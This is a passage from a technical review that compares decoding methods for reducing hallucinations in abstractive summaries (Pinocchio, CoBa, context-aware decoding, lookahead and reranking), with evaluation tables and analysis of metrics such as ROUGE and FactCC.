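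| Test set | Decoder | Outputs | Fully consistent (5) | Consistency of 4 or 5 | Mean consistency | Mean fluency | Mean relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | Beam search | 282 | 28.7% | 70.9% | 3.908 | 4.794 | 4.887 |
| XSum | Pinocchio | 211 | 42.2% | 82.0% | 4.190 | 4.649 | 4.886 |
| SCD | Beam search | 268 | 20.9% | 55.2% | 3.612 | 4.537 | 4.925 |
| SCD | Pinocchio | 207 | 39.6% | 76.8% | 4.082 | 4.338 | 4.816 |

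King and colleagues summarize this as an average improvement in consistency of 68%, though the abstract of their published version gives 67%. The 68% is the mean of two relative gains in precision, 47% on XSum (0.422 / 0.287) and 89% on SCD (0.396 / 0.209). In percentage points, the gains are 13.5 and 18.7. The relative gains look larger because BART's precision was so low to begin with. More than half of Pinocchio's outputs still contained something unsupported.

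To measure agreement, all three annotators rated the same 30 outputs from each dataset, 15 from each decoder. Any two of them gave the same consistency score 66% of the time on XSum and 55% on SCD. They agreed about which decoder's output was more consistent, or that neither was, in 69% of comparisons on XSum and 67% on SCD. In most of the other comparisons, one annotator saw a tie and the other didn't. They picked opposite winners in 5% of comparisons on SCD and never on XSum.

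The direction of the change is therefore fairly reliable, but the exact share of fully consistent outputs is less so because it depends on how one person distinguished a 4 from a 5.

One published example shows how hard that line is to draw. In an article about hotels in Northern Ireland, the Hotels Federation called for a strategy and the tourism body, Tourism NI, said it expected one by early the following year. With beam search, BART wrote that the federation had called on the Northern Ireland Executive, which the article doesn't mention. That summary scored 3. With Pinocchio, BART wrote that the federation and Tourism NI had both urged a new strategy, with the industry "set for another big year". This summary scored 5, but another annotator could reasonably have given it a 4, because Tourism NI hadn't urged anything in the article.

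### Recall and the unanswered inputs

King and colleagues count an output as correct only if its consistency score is 5, and they conclude that Pinocchio improves precision "without hurting recall". The next table converts their percentages into approximate numbers of inputs.

| Result | XSum, beam search | XSum, Pinocchio | SCD, beam search | SCD, Pinocchio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully consistent (5) | 81 | 89 | 56 | 82 |
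| Minor details unsupported (4) | 119 | 84 | 92 | 77 |
| Key details made up, or worse (1–3) | 82 | 38 | 120 | 48 |
| No output | 0 | 71 | 0 | 61 |

On XSum, recall rises from 81/282 (28.7%) to 89/282 (31.6%), and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rises from 0.287 to 0.361. The claim is correct by this definition, but a difference of eight summaries could easily be due to chance, and a quarter of readers get no summary. On SCD, recall rises from 20.9% to 30.6%, which is harder to attribute to chance.

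The XSum result reverses if a score of 4 counts as acceptable. Beam search then produces about 200 acceptable summaries and Pinocchio produces 173, so recall falls from 71% with beam search to 61% with Pinocchio. On SCD, recall still rises, from 55% to 59%.

Which decoder is better for XSum therefore depends on how much harm a bad summary does. If a fully consistent summary scores one point, one with minor errors half a point, and an abstention zero, beam search scores 140.5 points and Pinocchio 131, before any penalty for summaries with made-up key details. Beam search writes 44 more of those, so Pinocchio scores higher if the penalty for each is more than about 0.22 points. For most uses, the penalty should probably be higher than that. On SCD, Pinocchio scores higher even without a penalty.

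The gain in recall on SCD may not carry over to the Wikipedia test set, where nobody rated the outputs. With 40% coverage, Pinocchio would need 52% precision to reach 20.9% recall, and its precision on the computer science concepts was only 39.6%. But BART's recall would probably be lower on the Wikipedia set too, since those sources support less of what a description needs, so the comparison could go either way.

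Precision and recall also don't measure whether a summary leaves out supported details, such as "Hibernian" in the worked example. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) describes this problem in summaries of patents, where BART and PEGASUS often left out key claims but still scored well on accuracy. In image captioning, Yang and colleagues could measure the loss directly by counting the real objects that a stricter threshold removed. Pinocchio's closest equivalent is its relevance score, which didn't change on XSum. But that score has only three values, and nearly every summary gets the highest, so it wouldn't reflect most small omissions.

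### How much comes from skipping

Pinocchio can raise average consistency by changing what BART writes or by skipping inputs that BART handles badly. King and colleagues don't separate the two effects, but their averages allow an estimate. BART's beam search summaries of the skipped inputs scored 0.44 points below its overall mean on XSum and 0.30 below on SCD.

On XSum, the 71 skipped summaries average 0.44 below the mean, so leaving only the other 211 raises the mean by 71 × 0.44 / 211, or 0.15. That is about half of the total gain of 0.28, and changes to the text account for the other 0.13. On SCD, skipping raises the mean by 61 × 0.30 / 207, or 0.09, about a fifth of the total gain of 0.47.

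Running ordinary beam search and withholding the same 71 summaries would give about half of the XSum gain. Withholding summaries can't raise recall, though, so the increase from 81 to 89 must come from changed text. Rewriting probably added more than eight correct summaries, since Pinocchio may also have skipped some inputs that BART had summarized correctly. If it skipped ten of these, rewriting must have added 18.

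Direct comparisons on the inputs that Pinocchio answered give the same picture:

| Test set | Pinocchio more consistent | Equal | Beam search more consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 24% | 63% | 13% |
| SCD | 44% | 40% | 16% |

On XSum, Pinocchio made roughly one summary worse for every two it improved. It improved the summary of the story about the unidentified tablets. With Pinocchio, BART wrote that police had described an "unidentified" drug, which the article supports.

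SCD descriptions have several sentences, and Pinocchio deletes the ones with high entropy. Some of the 0.38 points that don't come from skipping whole inputs may therefore come from deleting sentences, so the larger effect on SCD doesn't necessarily mean that the search works better there.

### Why ROUGE falls

ROUGE measures how much a summary overlaps with the reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighboring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. For the inputs that Pinocchio answered in the full test sets, the scores were:

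| Test set | Decoder | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | Beam search | 0.442 | 0.207 | 0.349 |
| XSum | Pinocchio | 0.431 | 0.196 | 0.338 |
| SCD | Beam search | 0.398 | 0.189 | 0.291 |
| SCD | Pinocchio | 0.391 | 0.181 | 0.284 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Both | 0.438 | 0.209 | 0.372 |

The ROUGE-1 comparison depends on using the same inputs for both decoders. Beam search scores 0.380 on all 5,839 SCD inputs, so comparing that score with Pinocchio's 0.391 would make Pinocchio look better, although it scores lower than beam search on the same inputs.

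King and colleagues attribute the drop on XSum to BART's skill at reproducing the dataset's formulas. Reproducing them raises ROUGE by increasing word overlap with the reference. For the Graham article, BART's 19-word summary got three details wrong but shares nine words with the 15-word reference, so its ROUGE-1 is 2 × 9 / (19 + 15), or 0.53. The summary "Former Hibs player Graham has joined a Gloucestershire club" is consistent with the article but shares only three words with the reference, so it scores 0.25.

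A summarizer can raise its expected ROUGE-1 score by guessing. If a summary of n words shares m of them with a reference of r words, its score is F = 2m / (n + r). Adding a word with probability p of matching changes the expected score to 2(m + p) / (n + r + 1), which is higher than F whenever p is greater than F/2. At BART's average score of about 0.44, any guess with more than a 22% chance of matching raises the expected score. A guess at a footballer's position can easily be that likely to match without any support from the article.

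King and colleagues also looked at the five summaries where beam search outscored Pinocchio by the most on ROUGE-L. One was the notice "All pictures are copyrighted", which BART wrote four times on the test set. Three others followed patterns from the training data, such as a football team extending its lead at the top of the table. None of BART's test summaries that followed those patterns was fully consistent. The remaining summary was consistent and followed no obvious pattern, so some of the ROUGE that Pinocchio lost came from good text.

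Other research supports the view that ROUGE barely measures consistency on XSum. *LLM-ReSum* compares automatic scores with human judgments of 239 BART summaries from that dataset, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. For all three versions of ROUGE, τ was close to zero. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) cites an earlier large study that found no correlation between ROUGE and faithfulness to the source.

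Keeping to the source doesn't always lower ROUGE. CoBa-d raised Flan-T5's ROUGE-L on XSum from 0.422 to 0.462, but Liu and colleagues had put the reference sentence back into each article, so staying close to the source also meant staying close to the reference. On Newsroom, a news dataset they didn't alter this way, ROUGE-L fell slightly, from 0.312 to 0.306.

### Automatic measures of consistency

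FactCC and FEQA compare the summary with the source instead of the reference. FactCC is a classifier trained to recognize summaries that contradict their source. Its developers made the training examples by altering summaries automatically, as *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) explains. FEQA generates questions from the summary and checks whether the source gives the same answers.

King and colleagues compared both with their own annotations on XSum:

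| Comparison with the annotators | FactCC | FEQA |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's τ | −0.02 | 0.233 |
| Picked the same winner, when there was one | 52.8% | 58.5% |
| Average difference between the two summaries, when annotators saw a tie | 1.354 | 0.108 |
| Average difference, when annotators saw a winner | 1.699 | 0.113 |

FactCC was barely better than chance, which would pick the right winner 50% of the time. A good measure would give two equally consistent summaries similar scores, but the last two rows show that FEQA's scores differed almost as much for ties as for clear winners.

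FactCC also treats consistency as a yes-or-no question. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* points out that it therefore cannot tell a loosely paraphrased sentence from a completely fabricated one. Pinocchio often raises a rating from 3 to 4, and a yes-or-no measure can miss that improvement. FactCC's weak results are also a reason for caution about CoBa, because Liu and colleagues evaluated it only with automatic measures, including FactCC.

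Newer measures are much better. On the 239 BART summaries, *LLM-ReSum* reports a τ of 0.37 for SummaC, which tests whether the source entails each sentence, and 0.62 for a majority vote among three language models. The vote is less reliable for long documents. It reached only 0.40 on scientific papers averaging about 27,000 words, compared with 0.70 for SummaC.

Larger models judge factual consistency well even on long documents. In *DocScope* (2026), GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with human labels about 91% of the time (Cohen's κ of 0.77 to 0.79), at a cost of two to three cents per question. At that price, scoring both decoders' summaries of all 8,345 XSum articles that Pinocchio answered would cost a few hundred dollars. This would be a useful check on the current result, which depends on 211 summaries with one rating each.

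### Compared with correcting a finished summary

Another way to improve consistency is to repair the summary after the model writes it. King and colleagues compared Pinocchio with a fact corrector that Chenguang Zhu and colleagues published in 2021. The corrector extracts facts from the article into a knowledge graph and uses them to rewrite the summary.

The corrector changed 594 (about 5%) of the summaries that another model, UniLM, had written for the XSum test set. King and colleagues checked 100 of these changes. Those that made a summary more consistent outnumbered those that made it less consistent by 15, which corresponds to a net improvement of less than 1% across the whole test set. They put Pinocchio's net improvement at about 8.5%. This seems to be the difference between the 24% of summaries it improved and the 13% it made worse, multiplied by its coverage.

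Pinocchio clearly changes more, but the comparison is somewhat biased in its favor. The corrector worked on a different model's summaries and left every article with a summary. King and colleagues also didn't count 579 cases in which the corrector only cut off the end of a summary. Some of those cuts may have removed a hallucination, as Pinocchio does when it deletes a sentence.

### The errors that remain

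About 58% of Pinocchio's XSum summaries and 60% of its SCD descriptions were not fully consistent. Most of these had only minor problems, but 18% and 23%, respectively, scored 3 or lower.

King and colleagues also found that about a fifth of the inconsistent SCD descriptions they examined involved heavy mathematical notation. The support checks are poorly suited to formulas because the same symbol can have different meanings within a paper, so finding "x" in the attended text is little evidence that an equation is right.

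A summary of an article about a university strike shows how an error can pass when its words come from the source. A spokesman for the employers had predicted "minor impact and minimal student disruption". With Pinocchio, BART wrote that universities had warned of "minor disruption", in quotation marks. Both words are in the article, but nobody had said them together. The summary also placed the dispute in England, which the article doesn't mention. It scored 4 for consistency but 3 for relevance, because "improved pay offer" was misleading for a 1.1% rise that the union had called an insult.

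A decoder would have to check the whole phrase to catch the false quotation. This would be easy for quotations, since a program could search the article for the exact words between the quotation marks. Wrong paraphrases are harder to catch because the program would have to compare meanings.

### Does fluency have to fall?

Fluency fell by 0.145 points on XSum and 0.199 on SCD. If every affected output lost exactly one point, about one in seven outputs on XSum and one in five on SCD would be affected. King and colleagues consider some loss unavoidable. They argue that pretrained models are most fluent when they write their most probable text, so steering them away from it is "bound to reduce fluency".

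Pinocchio doesn't reduce fluency in every summary. For the strike article, beam search produced a sentence with "in a row over pay, in a dispute", which the annotator gave 3 for fluency, while Pinocchio's version got 5. The averages are also a somewhat lopsided test of whether Pinocchio reduces fluency, because BART already scored 4.794 out of 5 on XSum and so had much more room to get worse than to improve.

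More probable text tends to be better, but only up to a point. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) explains that a model trained on human writing should give higher probabilities to text that resembles it. But in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), people rated responses with a wide range of model probabilities, and the highest-rated ones were not the most probable. Extremely probable text tended to be repetitive or nonsensical. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) reports that good text usually has a probability close to what is typical for the model, not the highest possible. A decoder could therefore move away from the most probable text without making it worse, at least when there are many good ways to continue. A one-sentence news summary has fewer good continuations than a conversation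 or a story.

*Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (Yang, Si and Lin, 2025) also provides direct evidence that a decoder can improve faithfulness without losing fluency. Its method combines the model's predictions with and without a supplied document, then favors tokens that resemble the document or attend to it strongly. Five annotators compared 200 replies that Llama-2-7B-chat wrote in conversations. They found the method more faithful than greedy decoding and preferred it for naturalness 1.5 times as often. But the greedy replies often copied long passages from the document, which sounds unnatural in a conversation, so they were easier to improve on than BART's news summaries.

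The loss also depends on how a decoder steers the model. In the same study, context-aware decoding, which strengthens the document's influence on each token, lowered an automatic coherence score from 57.3 to 52.8, while Yang, Si and Lin's method scored 57.6. So "bound to" is too strong as a general claim. A small loss is still likely for Pinocchio, because it has to continue with less probable words when it rejects the model's most probable ones, and its support checks don't measure how well the sentence reads.

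The size of the loss is less certain than it looks in the table, because the fluency averages cover different inputs. Beam search has ratings for all 282 articles, but Pinocchio has them only for the 211 it answered. If beam search was less fluent on the skipped articles, where it was also less consistent, then its average fluency on the other 211 was above 4.794 and Pinocchio's real loss was larger. CoBa has no human ratings of fluency, and automated judges are a poor substitute. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that language models agreed moderately with experts about consistency, but that agreement on fluency was much weaker and sometimes negative.

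## Rejecting tokens compared with reweighting them and looking ahead

Pinocchio and CoBa leave the model's probabilities as they are and reject tokens that fail a test. Context-aware decoding instead changes the probabilities, favoring words that the source makes more likely. Lookahead decoding drafts the rest of the summary before choosing a word. Reranking generates several complete summaries and returns the one that agrees best with the source.

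### Raising tokens that depend on the source

As Shi, Han and colleagues describe it in *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023), context-aware decoding runs the model twice at every step, once with the source and once without it. It then gives each token v the probability

p(v) ∝ p_with(v)^(1+α) / p_without(v)^α,

rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. With α = 0 this is ordinary decoding. Shi and colleagues used 0.5 for summaries.

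In this invented example, the summary has reached "have signed" and only three words are possible:

| Next word | With the article | Without it | Reweighted, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| midfielder | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Graham | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| player | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.06 |

The decoder chooses "Graham" because the model would hardly ever write it without the article. But if the only candidates were "midfielder" and "striker", and the article changed neither probability, the formula would change nothing and the decoder would still guess, because it has no way to reject every candidate. The formula would also raise the probability of "striker" if the article mentioned a goal, since it measures how much the article changes a word's probability, not whether the article supports the word.

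Huang points out another weakness of such formulas. They can promote a word that is implausible even with the source if its probability without the source is tiny. In the example, a word with a probability of one in a thousand with the article and one in a billion without it would overtake "midfielder". Decoders can prevent this by considering only words that are reasonably probable before the formula is applied.

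Context-aware decoding improved automatic measures of consistency for all eight models that Shi and colleagues tested on XSum and CNN/Daily Mail. For an XSum article about an actor called Lally, ordinary sampling produced a summary that called him "Pat Lally" and gave his age as 82. The summary produced with context-aware decoding left out both details and named two of his television series, which were in the article.

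In *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022) apply a similar correction only when the model is uncertain. Their decoder subtracts λ · log p_without(v) from the token's log probability if the entropy reaches a threshold. With BART on XSum, this made almost no difference. One automatic measure of consistency rose from 0.126 to 0.128, and FactCC fell from 0.232 to 0.227.

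### Drafting the ending first

In the "I live in New York" example, CoBa detects the problem only after writing "in", while a lookahead decoder can detect it beforehand.

Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, do this as follows:

1. Take the most probable next tokens.
2. For each one, write the rest of the summary greedily.
3. Score each finished draft against the source with BS-Fact, which measures how closely the draft's words match words in the source, using a language model's embeddings.
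4. Add w times this score to the log probability of the text up to and including the candidate token.
5. Keep the token with the best total, discard the drafts, and repeat.

The formula is

f(yₜ) = log P(y₁ … yₜ | x) + w · max h(draft, x),

where h is the BS-Fact score and the maximum matters only if the decoder writes several drafts per token. Wan and colleagues complete every draft because measures of consistency work badly on unfinished text. *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization* (2022) also completes partial summaries during the search, but scores them by the probability that the source entails them.

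The drafts take a lot of computation. With five candidates per step, a 20-token summary needs about 950 draft tokens, and a 40-token summary about 3,900. In one of Wan and colleagues' tests, lookahead took 3.00 seconds per summary, compared with 0.39 for greedy decoding. Wan and colleagues also trained BART on summaries written with lookahead, then used greedy decoding with the trained model. It took 0.49 seconds per summary and kept a little over half of lookahead's improvement on DAE, an automatic measure of factual errors.

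### Choosing among finished summaries

Beam search already produces several complete summaries, so a program can score them all and return the best. Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, used entailment models, which estimate the probability N(d, s) that one sentence d implies another, s. A summary with n sentences gets the score

σ(S) = (1/n) Σⱼ max N(d, sⱼ),

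where the maximum runs over the sentences of the source. Each summary sentence therefore needs only one source sentence to support it, and the score is the average over the summary.

This average can hide a false sentence. If three sentences score 0.95 and a fabricated one scores 0.05, the summary gets 0.725 and ranks above one whose four sentences all score 0.70. The formula can also penalize a correct sentence that combines facts from two source sentences, because neither supports all of it.

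The entailment models were the bigger problem. For 107 articles, Falke and colleagues had five summaries each, with at least one correct and one incorrect. Beam search ranked an incorrect summary first 42.1% of the time. The best entailment model, based on BERT, reduced this to 28.0%, but two of the five models made it worse. On 100 test articles, reranking with a different model raised the number of incorrect summaries from 26 to 29. (The BERT model wasn't available in time for this test.)

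In one example, a house built for a former Australian prime minister had opened for inspection a day after his death. A false summary said that the house "was built for inspection", and all five models gave at least a 96% probability that the source implied this. Falke and colleagues suggest that the models relied too much on words shared by the source and the summary, and had been trained on text unlike news. *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (2020) got better rankings by checking the grammatical relations within a sentence one at a time, which tests more closely who did what.

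Wan and colleagues reranked ten beam search summaries with a weighted combination of four consistency measures, with weights fitted to human judgments. They then asked people to rate 200 XSum summaries from each method:

| Decoding | No factual error | Major factual error | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.0% | 43.0% | 3.0 |
| Beam search | 43.5% | 44.5% | 1.8 |
| Beam search with reranking | 49.5% | 36.5% | 1.0 |
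| Beam search with lookahead | 56.5% | 31.5% | 17.7 |

Informativeness is the percentage of times raters picked a summary as the most informative of five, minus the percentage of times they picked it as the least informative. Lookahead did best on every measure. Its summaries copied more from the articles and reworded them less, but this loss was small compared with the gain in consistency. On CNN/Daily Mail, 98.0% of the beam search summaries had no factual error, so neither method had much to improve.

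Reranking probably helped less because it can only choose among summaries BART has already written. If all ten contain an invented first name, the program has to return one of them unless it can also abstain.

Lookahead's gain of 13 percentage points over beam search is about the same as Pinocchio's 13.5 on XSum, and lookahead summarized every article, while Pinocchio skipped a quarter. This is a reason to doubt that rejecting tokens is the better approach when computing time is plentiful, although the raters and scales were different, so the gains aren't directly comparable.

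### How local bans distort probabilities

The earlier example with AA and AB showed that banning tokens one at a time can make some texts too probable. The distortion is worse when the model gives those texts a low probability. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that after "have signed" the model gives "Hibernian" a probability of 0.6 and "Graham" 0.4, and that the source doesn't support "midfielder".

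| Text after "have signed" | Model's probability | With "midfielder" banned locally | Among acceptable texts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hibernian midfielder | 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 | 0 | 0 |
| Hibernian player | 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.070 |
| Graham from | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.465 |
| Graham on | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.465 |

A decoder that samples with local bans writes "Hibernian" 60% of the time. The ban on "midfielder" applies only at the next word, where "player" is the only option left, so "Hibernian player" makes up 60% of the output. If the decoder instead sampled complete texts and kept only the acceptable ones, "Hibernian player" would make up 7% of them (0.03 / 0.43).

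To get the right proportions one token at a time, the decoder would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model then finishes the text acceptably. This chance is 0.05 after "Hibernian" and 1 after "Graham", so the weights are 0.03 and 0.40.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, found this distortion in a real model. They asked Mixtral for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, and its output was correct about 90% of the time. When they imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 and any five-digit string starting with 1, just 30% of the outputs ended in 1, because every string that started with 0 had to become 00000. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, give the exact figures for a model that assigns every string the same probability. The grammar allows 17 strings, so 00000 should have a probability of 1/17, but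 local bans raise it to 1/2.

Backtracking doesn't necessarily remove the distortion. In one of Melcer and colleagues' simulations, a model wrote three letters, each A, B or C with equal probability, and the rules forbade every text starting with A except AAC. That leaves 19 acceptable texts, so AAC should appear about 5% of the time. A decoder that backtracks only from dead ends starts with A a third of the time and then backtracks until it reaches AAC, so AAC appears about 33% of the time. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that a class of faster decoders, which draft several tokens and roll back the rejected ones, has the same distortion.

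Pinocchio and greedy CoBa search for probable text rather than sampling, so they aren't meant to reproduce these proportions. They can still choose a probable beginning whose only acceptable endings are improbable, and the result may read badly. CoBa's threshold can sometimes prevent this. In the example, it would reject "player" at 0.05, go back, and choose "Graham". Pinocchio would keep "player" if the word passed any of its checks.

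Discarding complete texts until one is acceptable gives exactly the right proportions. This takes 2.3 attempts on average in the example, but far more for long texts with many possible errors. Özgü and colleagues report that methods which correct the proportions through repeated sampling can be 20 times slower than local bans. Their own method takes at most 1.25 times as long as local bans. It trains a small model on 1,000 outputs to estimate the chance of a valid ending from the state of the grammar checker. Adapting it to summarization would require labeled training summaries and other signals to predict from, because there is no grammar of supported statements. Lookahead roughly estimates a similar chance from one draft per candidate.

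### CoBa against the alternatives

Liu and colleagues compared CoBa with context-aware decoding and lookahead on the same articles. For Flan-T5 with greedy decoding on 5,000 Newsroom articles, they found:

| Method | AlignScore | FactCC | BS-Fact | ROUGE-L with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.765 | 0.604 | 0.919 | 0.312 |
| Context-aware decoding | 0.746 | 0.490 | 0.916 | 0.281 |
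| Lookahead at every token | 0.816 | 0.662 | 0.933 | 0.322 |
| CoBa | 0.821 | 0.674 | 0.923 | 0.313 |
| CoBa-d | 0.865 | 0.709 | 0.926 | 0.306 |

CoBa-d, the version with the distance check, also had the highest AlignScore on XSum and CNN/Daily Mail. Plain CoBa beat lookahead only on Newsroom; on XSum, it scored 0.752 to lookahead's 0.767.

CoBa's clearest advantage over lookahead is speed. Lookahead took 108 hours for the 5,000 articles, or about 78 seconds each, and CoBa was more than ten times faster. Looking ahead at every second token gave an AlignScore of 0.811, nearly as good as looking ahead at every token, but looking ahead at only every fourth token lowered the score to 0.774.

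Context-aware decoding made greedy summaries worse but did well in Shi and colleagues' tests, which may be explained by the fact that Shi and colleagues sampled their summaries. When Liu and colleagues sampled too, context-aware decoding raised AlignScore from 0.636 to 0.694, still below the score for plain greedy decoding. Part of the benefit may come from making sampling less random. If the model assigns equal probability to the candidates without the source, the formula with α = 0.5 has the same effect as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.67.

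CoBa's gains were also much larger with sampling. CoBa-d raised AlignScore from 0.636 to 0.857 with sampling and from 0.765 to 0.865 with greedy decoding. Adding context-aware decoding to greedy CoBa-d lowered the score to 0.820, so the gains from the two methods are not simply additive.

With LLaMA, CoBa-d improved AlignScore only from 0.701 to 0.729 on Newsroom, and by less than 0.01 on the other two datasets. Liu and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to LLaMA's summaries already being more faithful. Their AlignScores don't support this on Newsroom or CNN/Daily Mail, where LLaMA started well below Flan-T5. CoBa's checks may work less well on LLaMA, or AlignScore may score its much longer summaries differently.

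### How far to trust the comparison

Nobody rated these summaries by hand, and the automatic measures may favor CoBa-d because its distance check encourages copying. Lookahead has a similar advantage on BS-Fact, which it uses to choose its words, and BS-Fact is the only consistency measure in the table on which Lookahead did best.

On Newsroom, CoBa-d lowered BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity to the reference summaries, from 0.441 to 0.428, while lookahead raised it to 0.451. This drop is weak evidence of a loss in quality, because it is small and the references have their own style. But it suggests that CoBa-d's lead on AlignScore overstates its advantage over lookahead.

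We can learn little from the XSum results about the problem Pinocchio was built for, because adding the reference summaries to the articles left the decoders with fewer empty slots.

Tuning may have favored CoBa as well. Liu and colleagues tried a range of thresholds for CoBa on Newsroom, but took the main settings for context-aware decoding and lookahead from the original papers.

Huang's review adds that a comparison with a backtracking decoder must give both methods the same budget of tokens or time, since backtracking gives a decoder extra chances to fix its mistakes. Liu and colleagues' timings show that CoBa uses time better than lookahead, but not whether it is better than writing several summaries in the same time and reranking them, because the comparison didn't include reranking.

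### When the source is wrong

All of these methods treat the source as correct. Huang notes that if a passage contains a wrong date, that date may be the token whose probability depends most on the passage. Context-aware decoding can then make the answer more faithful to the passage but less accurate. CoBa-d's distance check would also accept the wrong date.

NQ-Swap, one of Shi and colleagues' tests, replaces the correct answer in a document with a random name and counts the replacement as correct. Context-aware decoding raised LLaMA-30B's score on this test from 9.6% to 37.7%. A summary should follow its document in this way, but a model that follows an old article can give an outdated answer to someone who asks who runs a company today. On ordinary questions with unaltered documents, the method lowered the larger Flan-T5 model's score from 85.5% to 82.5%, although it helped models that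 hadn't trained on those questions.

Huang recommends testing each method on correct passages, misleading passages and passages that omit the answer. The last group matters most for the decoders discussed here, because it shows whether they leave a detail out or replace one guess with another.

### What each method needs from the model

Many companies offer their models only through an online service, which limits what a decoder can do. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) notes that its method didn't work with services such as OpenAI's, because they didn't provide the next-token distribution. The methods compared here differ in how much they need:

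| Method | Access required |
|---|---|
| Pinocchio | Next-token probabilities, attention weights, embeddings and control of the search |
| CoBa | Next-token probabilities and the ability to continue from an edited text |
| CoBa-d | The same, plus token embeddings |
| Context-aware decoding | Next-token scores with and without the source |
| Lookahead | The most probable next tokens, their probabilities and the ability to continue from each |
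| Reranking | Several finished texts |

Plain CoBa could work with a fairly limited service. With a threshold of 0.2, the service would only need to return the top five probabilities and let the user continue from any point. However, sending a new request for every token would be slow.

If a service returns only finished text, reranking is the only method in the table that works. Reranking needs a separate model to judge consistency, and the program can abstain if every candidate scores too low.

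Another option for closed models is to edit a finished draft. Huang compares two editors given the same retrieved evidence. On drafts that answered questions from Natural Questions, EFEC, a trained editor, raised the score for support from the evidence by 12.9 points but fully preserved the draft's original intent in only 16% of cases. RARR, which needs only text access to a language model, raised the score by 8.0 points and preserved the intent in 90% of cases.
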